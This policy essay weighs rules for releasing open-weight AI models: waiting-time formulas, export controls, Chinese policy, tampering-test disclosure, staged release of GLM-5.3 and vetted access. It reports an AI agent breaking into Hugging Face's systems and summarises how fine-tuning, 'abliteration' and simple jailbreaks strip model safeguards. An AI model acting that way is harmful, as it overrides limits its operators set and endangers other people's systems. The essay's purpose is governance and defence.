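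While a developer withholds a model, each group finds an adequate substitute at some rate λ, and its average wait is 1/λ years. A group with λ = 2 waits six months on average. If the withheld model has usefulness q to that group, publishing it now adds the following to the group's expected capability t years later:

added capability = q × e^(−λt)

The second factor is the chance that the group would still have had no substitute by then. When the model is equally useful to attackers and defenders, withholding it causes a longer delay for whichever side finds substitutes more slowly. The table applies the formula after one year and assumes a usefulness of 1 unless stated otherwise.

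| Case | Attackers' rate | Defenders' rate | Added to attackers | Added to defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commey's baseline rates | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Attackers have few substitutes | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Attackers have many substitutes | 2 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| The same, but the model is five times as useful to attackers | 2 | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

A badly designed national rule could produce the third case. Suppose that Chinese releases give attackers a substitute after six months on average, while American law bars companies from using Chinese models, so that defenders wait two years. After one year, only 14% of attackers would lack a substitute, compared with 61% of defenders. Enforcing the rule against commercial users would have made the imbalance worse. (A release lag is only a rough stand-in for these waiting times, as Commey points out, because a group also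 needs the hardware and skill to use what it downloads.)

Defenders had a similar problem in July 2026, when an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. The company's staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions with hosted commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack code. The staff completed the analysis by running GLM-5.2 on their own machines. The incident shows the value of having a model's weights, but a vetted defender could also hold a private copy of an unreleased model.

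The formula doesn't determine whether publishing is wise. Opportunistic attackers have almost no substitutes for the model, so publishing gives them nearly its full usefulness, and nobody can withdraw the model afterwards. Commey weighs these harms against the benefits of wider access and compares four policies: keeping the model hosted, giving it to selected defenders before publishing it, publishing it with ordinary safeguards, and publishing it with minimal safeguards.

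Across 2,048 combinations of assumed values, publishing with ordinary safeguards came out best in 43.6%, early access for defenders in 31.3%, hosting in 18.3% and minimal safeguards in 6.8%. Hosting came out best most often when casual misuse was severe and attackers had few substitutes. But its share rose to 32.3% when Commey widened the ranges of the assumptions and fell to 7.7% when they were narrowed. None of the values comes from data, so a regulator can't use the percentages to judge how often withholding is right.

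Commey also assumes that sophisticated attackers can strip any safeguard from published weights. A durable safeguard would change the result, because publishing would then help attackers less. In cybersecurity, it would probably help defenders less too, since attackers and defenders need many of the same skills.

### What American law can reach

Export controls already require licences before some technology can leave the country, but they have not so far applied to published weights. A Commerce Department rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights. A company could therefore have avoided the requirement by publishing its model's weights. The department dropped the rule two days before it was due to take effect.

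The department went further in June 2026, when it directed Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the grounds for such a broad requirement unprecedented. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers.

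Cheung and Wang wrote two months later that the US government had no legal tool for controlling weights. That seems right for published weights but overstated for unpublished ones, at least if the courts uphold the department's approach. Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risks if they apply at the right chokepoints. The developer is the obvious chokepoint. Publishing weights sends them to every country at once, so a licence requirement could in principle work as an approval before release. A contributor to Just Security, another law and policy publication, objects that developers would have to check who their users were, which would end open access, and that the controls would do little about misuse within the United States.

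A licence to publish also raises a free speech question. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics, challenged export restrictions that kept him from sharing an encryption algorithm. His case helped establish that the First Amendment can protect source code in some circumstances. One contributor to Lawfare argues that this protection shouldn't extend to weights, because people use source code to express ideas to one another, whereas weights only instruct machines. Another Lawfare contributor considers language models close to pure speech, because developers build them from human expression. On that view, a restriction would have to survive strict scrutiny, the most demanding test that American courts apply.

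Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* calls the free-speech objection to SB 1047 "quite weak", although its authors disagreed about whether the bill was good policy. The courts haven't settled the matter, and *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme.

Such a scheme would need clear standards for approval, prompt decisions and a right to go to court, and the government would have to justify a refusal. A numerical fine-tuning budget and a published pass mark would be much clearer standards than "credible evidence". Making the government justify a refusal is more difficult, because a tamper-resistance requirement normally makes the developer prove that release is safe. A regulator could avoid this problem by running the attacks itself and refusing permission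 only when a tampered copy proved dangerous.

### Signs from China

An agreement between the United States and China would cover nearly all of today's strongest open models. Hedlin cites one count in which American developers produced 59 significant models in 2025, Chinese developers 35, and French and British developers one each.

Some Chinese officials and scholars already want limits on model releases. *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026) reports that in mid-2026 the Ministry of Commerce talked with companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance about restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including open ones. *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (Trivium China, 2026) interprets the talks as an attempt to gain the kind of control over releases that Washington was developing with US companies.

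The law scholar Chen Bing proposed three tiers of regulation for AI models in May, at a meeting convened by a court within China's Supreme People's Court. Developers would register basic open models with a regulator, while frontier models would face a security assessment and export controls. Models that bear on national security would in principle stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models whose weights nobody may publish, including any that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. Cheung and Wang report both proposals and note that neither has become law. DeepSeek's December policy shows that at least one leading developer was willing to consider similar distinctions.

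China also has strong reasons to keep releasing open models. They win users abroad, help Chinese chipmakers tune their hardware, and partly make up for China's limited computing power, which DeepSeek's founder put at 5% of America's. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi Jinping called in a July speech for openness as well as security and control, without saying how to balance them. Because Chinese models trail American ones, Chinese officials may expect new dangers to appear in the United States first, leaving time to block a release at home. They might also decide that filtered training data and trained refusals are enough protection. A rule that accepted refusals would be much weaker than the one American supporters of tamper resistance want.

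In July, American officials threatened to investigate and sanction Chinese companies for distilling American models. The Chinese commerce ministry responded publicly, in remarks translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. A safety rule proposed during that dispute could easily look like another attempt to hold back Chinese companies. Hedlin argues that the United States would be more credible if it had frontier open-weight models, because the rule would then restrict both countries to a comparable degree. A contributor to Just Security adds that ending American open-weight development probably wouldn't slow China, and would push other countries towards Chinese models.

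Biological weapons look like the most promising subject for a first agreement. Neither government gains if private individuals can make a pathogen, whereas both have uses for cyberattacks. Webster thinks a demonstration of AI-assisted work on a pathogen could move Chinese leaders towards new controls.

It would also be unusually easy for each side to check the other's compliance. Inspectors can run the agreed attacks on published weights, whereas they can't see how a foreign laboratory trains a private model. However, they would find a violation only after the release.

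## What could be required short of proven resistance?

Inspectors can find a violation only if there is a pass mark, and no test is yet reliable enough to support one. In the meantime, a government could require things that developers already know how to do, such as publishing their tampering tests, releasing a model in stages, or letting defenders use it first.

### Publishing the tests

The lightest requirement would be for the developer of a capable open-weight model to attack the model's safeguards before release and publish the results. The developer would report the attacks, their cost, the number of runs, and what the model could do with its safeguards removed. It could release the weights whatever the results.

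Few developers do this voluntarily. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for the most popular 2025 model family from each of the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face in October 2025. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported tampering tests. Six of the ten mentioned curating training data for safety, and none mentioned training for tamper resistance. The paper notes that companies may have taken steps they didn't document.

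Thinking Machines has since reported fine-tuning tests on Inkling. However, Z.ai's model card for its August 2026 release, *GLM-5.3*, gives detailed hacking scores but no result for a tampered copy. Z.ai later co-wrote the framework in which Tse and colleagues call for such tests.

Developers could be required to publish their test results. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that, within weeks of gpt-oss's release in 2025, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. A disclosure duty would have let outsiders compare the three developers' models. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) calls for models to be tested, before any open release, for resistance to "abliteration", a way of stripping out refusals.

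The main weakness of a reporting requirement is that the developer chooses the attack, so a company could run a weak one and publish an impressive result. It could also publish a terrible result and release the model anyway. Nearly every honest report would show that ordinary refusals can be removed cheaply, so the informative result is what the model can do without them. The exact data and settings used in the attack should go only to a government institute.

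### A label with a date

A durability label would summarize the test report in a few lines distributed with the weights. This example is for an invented model, Hazel, with 30 billion weights, and it uses the same computing prices as before.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Safeguard | No virology knowledge, through data filtering |
| Largest attack survived | 300 million tokens, about $110 |
| Cheapest attack that succeeded | 900 million tokens, about $330 |
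| Attacks tried | Fine-tuning only, 40 settings, five runs each |
| Known gap | Answers virology questions when given the text |
| Date of test | 1 December 2026 |

Hazel's resistance is at most $330, and it may be less than $110 if someone finds a better attack than the 40 the testers tried.

The date matters because such results become outdated quickly. The preprint on TAR appeared in August 2024, and by December Qi and colleagues had broken the defence. A label based on the preprint would have been wrong by then, and someone who had downloaded the model in September might never have seen the correction. Tse and colleagues note that use restrictions often disappear when people upload modified versions of a model. Labels would probably disappear in the same way.

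Labels also create little market pressure on developers. Someone who buys a weak safe may lose their own money, but a hospital that downloads a model loses nothing when a stranger removes the safeguards from another copy, so it has little reason to prefer a model whose safeguards are hard to remove. Labels would be more useful to hosting platforms and government buyers, who could refuse models without them.

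### Two weeks with GLM-5.3

Under a staged-release duty, a developer would widen access in steps and stop if any step revealed a serious problem. None of the ten developers that Casper and colleagues examined reported doing this.

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. In Z.ai's own tests, it scored 84.5% at finding known vulnerabilities, slightly ahead of the best Anthropic and OpenAI models in the comparison. On a harder test of exploiting them, it scored 54.4, more than double its predecessor's 24.4 but well below those two rivals' 78.0 and 76.5.

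The GLM-5.3 weights went up on Hugging Face on 28 August (KIberblick's *GLM-5.3*, 2026). Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, to the best of his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay in releasing weights on safety grounds before (eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*).

The two weeks gave the partners a head start but didn't produce strong safeguards. A month after the release, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but anyone with the weights can check the GLM-5.3 result. The model card has shown about 410,000 downloads in a single month.

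Z.ai announced the length of the delay at the start and didn't say what finding would have extended it. A legal duty would need to name such findings, or developers could treat the stage as a waiting period. It would also need to include a stage that tests tampering. Casper and colleagues discuss a hosted fine-tuning service on which the developer leaves the training data unrestricted so that it can watch realistic misuse. Two weeks of that would show how quickly customers could train the model to stop refusing harmful requests, while the weights were still on the company's servers.

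The duty would have to cover related models too. Z.ai published the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, while the main model's weights were still private, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026). GLM-5.3 also has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from further training. Because GLM-5.2's weights were already public, a team with enough skill and computing could have started building a similar ability without waiting for Z.ai to release GLM-5.3.

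### A head start for defenders

Instead of setting a fixed waiting period, a rule could make the developer wait until defenders have had time to use the model. Anthropic tried early access with Claude Mythos Preview, whose weights it never released. In April 2026 it gave the model to trusted defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Fasano and colleagues think attackers first got a similarly capable model with GLM-5.3, which would mean defenders had a head start of between four and five months.

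How long defenders need depends more on repairing vulnerabilities than on finding them. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it also published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, or about nine per project. If none had been fixed and each project's maintainers could repair one a week, an average project would need about nine weeks, and users would then have to install the updates. A rule that tied release to repairs might have made Z.ai wait months.

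The regulator would need to cap the delay, since volunteers may never clear the list and another developer may publish an equally capable model first. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay, favours giving defenders access first but warns that blanket or permanent restrictions could centralise power and make society less resilient. A few months' delay helps much less in biology, where preparing a defence may take years.

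### Downloads for vetted users only

Some developers check the person as well as the request before allowing use of a dangerous ability. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) argues that the same question can be harmless from one person and harmful from another, so a filter that reads only the question will either block legitimate users or let attackers through. Checks on a user's identity or institution supply context that is harder to fake. OpenAI and Anthropic already require organisations to register before using their hosted models with the strongest exploit skills.

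Özcan and colleagues suggest that developers might one day offer some weights only to verified users for approved purposes, much as medical databases restrict access. For GLM-5.3, this would have let security teams run the model on their own machines while preventing most of those 410,000 downloads.

Releasing the weights only to vetted organisations still leaves a risk that one of them will leak the file or have it stolen. Suppose that each approved organisation has a 0.5% chance of leaking the weights each year. With 20 organisations, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 10%. With 200, it is 1 − 0.995^200, or 63%. The scheme becomes riskier as it helps more people, and it excludes start-ups and academics who can't pass the checks.

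Technical locks might reduce the risk. Casper and colleagues describe splitting a model so that some layers stay on the developer's server. Attackers can rebuild small missing portions of small models, though, and nobody knows how well the approach would protect large ones. Developers could also encrypt the weights so that the model runs only on inputs they have encrypted. Current methods handle models with tens of millions of weights, but GLM-5.3 has 753 billion.

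Licences are a weaker form of vetting. GLM-5.3's licence allows anyone to fine-tune the model and use it commercially. It requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service, as IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reported. An attacker can ignore a licence. The Centre for Future Generations cites allegations that people used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's terms prohibited.

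### Measures that wait for a finding

In a July 2026 paper on biosecurity, Sophie Kim asks what the United States could do if Chinese open-weight models could help someone build a biological weapon. Kim worries that AI will supply the expertise that past attackers lacked. The cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and motivation when it tried to weaponise anthrax in 1993, but it used the wrong bacterial strain.

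The Counterfactual's *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* explains how Kim sorts the American options into four classes. The first three would apply only if the US government concluded that open-weight models posed an unacceptable risk, for instance after standardised tests of dual-use capabilities. Kim frames the options around biology but thinks they would also suit other kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks. Kim thinks the best outcome would be safeguards robust enough to make all these options unnecessary.

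This condition requires the government to test models and reach a conclusion before it restricts anything. That would protect developers from rules based on speculation, but the testing can finish after a model is released. CAISI, the American testing centre, published its assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber abilities on 17 September, 20 days after the weights became public. It found that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. A formal finding of unacceptable risk on that date could have justified limits on American companies that host or use the model, but it would have come too late to affect the release.

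### From reporting to a pass mark

A reporting duty could become a tamper-resistance requirement once published test results showed that models that pass do resist tampering. NTIA's *Policy Approaches*, part of the agency's 2024 report, describes a government that continuously evaluates models for evidence of unacceptable risk and keeps the capacity to respond. Applying that approach to tampering would mean collecting test results for several years before setting a passing score.

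Test results would first have to be comparable. A regulator could require all developers to report results in the same units, then send ten models to two laboratories. If the cheapest successful attack on a model costs $200 at one laboratory and $20,000 at the other, the figure reflects the laboratory more than the safeguard. A pass mark would be hard to defend until the two laboratories' figures usually agreed within, say, a factor of three.

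Safeguards would also have to keep their ratings after release. Suppose that outsiders attack n labelled models for a year and break none of them within the stated budget. The highest failure rate consistent with that record, at the usual 95% confidence level, is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is 26% for ten models and about 10% for 30. The calculation assumes that the models are similar and that the attackers tried hard, so a regulator would want to fund some of the attacks itself. The record must also include models that would be dangerous without their safeguards, because people have little reason to attack the safeguards on a harmless model.

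If no safeguard on a dangerous model kept its rating, the evidence would not justify setting a pass mark for durability. It might still justify limiting what a model can do once its safeguards are removed, provided that laboratories measured those capabilities consistently.

The Centre for Future Generations proposes that safety institutes and outside specialists define the thresholds and that governments turn them into policy. That division makes sense because laboratories can estimate what an attack costs, but how much risk the public should bear is a political question. Özcan and colleagues cite the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons as a possible model, since its Scientific Advisory Board routinely reviews how new technologies affect chemical weapons treaties. A similar board could review the published tampering tests each year and recommend a pass mark once it judged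 the tests good enough.

The legislature should decide in advance which regulator may adopt the recommendation, and set a deadline for that regulator to accept it or explain its refusal. Without a deadline, developers who didn't want a pass mark could delay it indefinitely by publishing weak tests. The government would also need to include open-weight models in its own testing from the start, unlike in the voluntary American review that MacCarthy describes.
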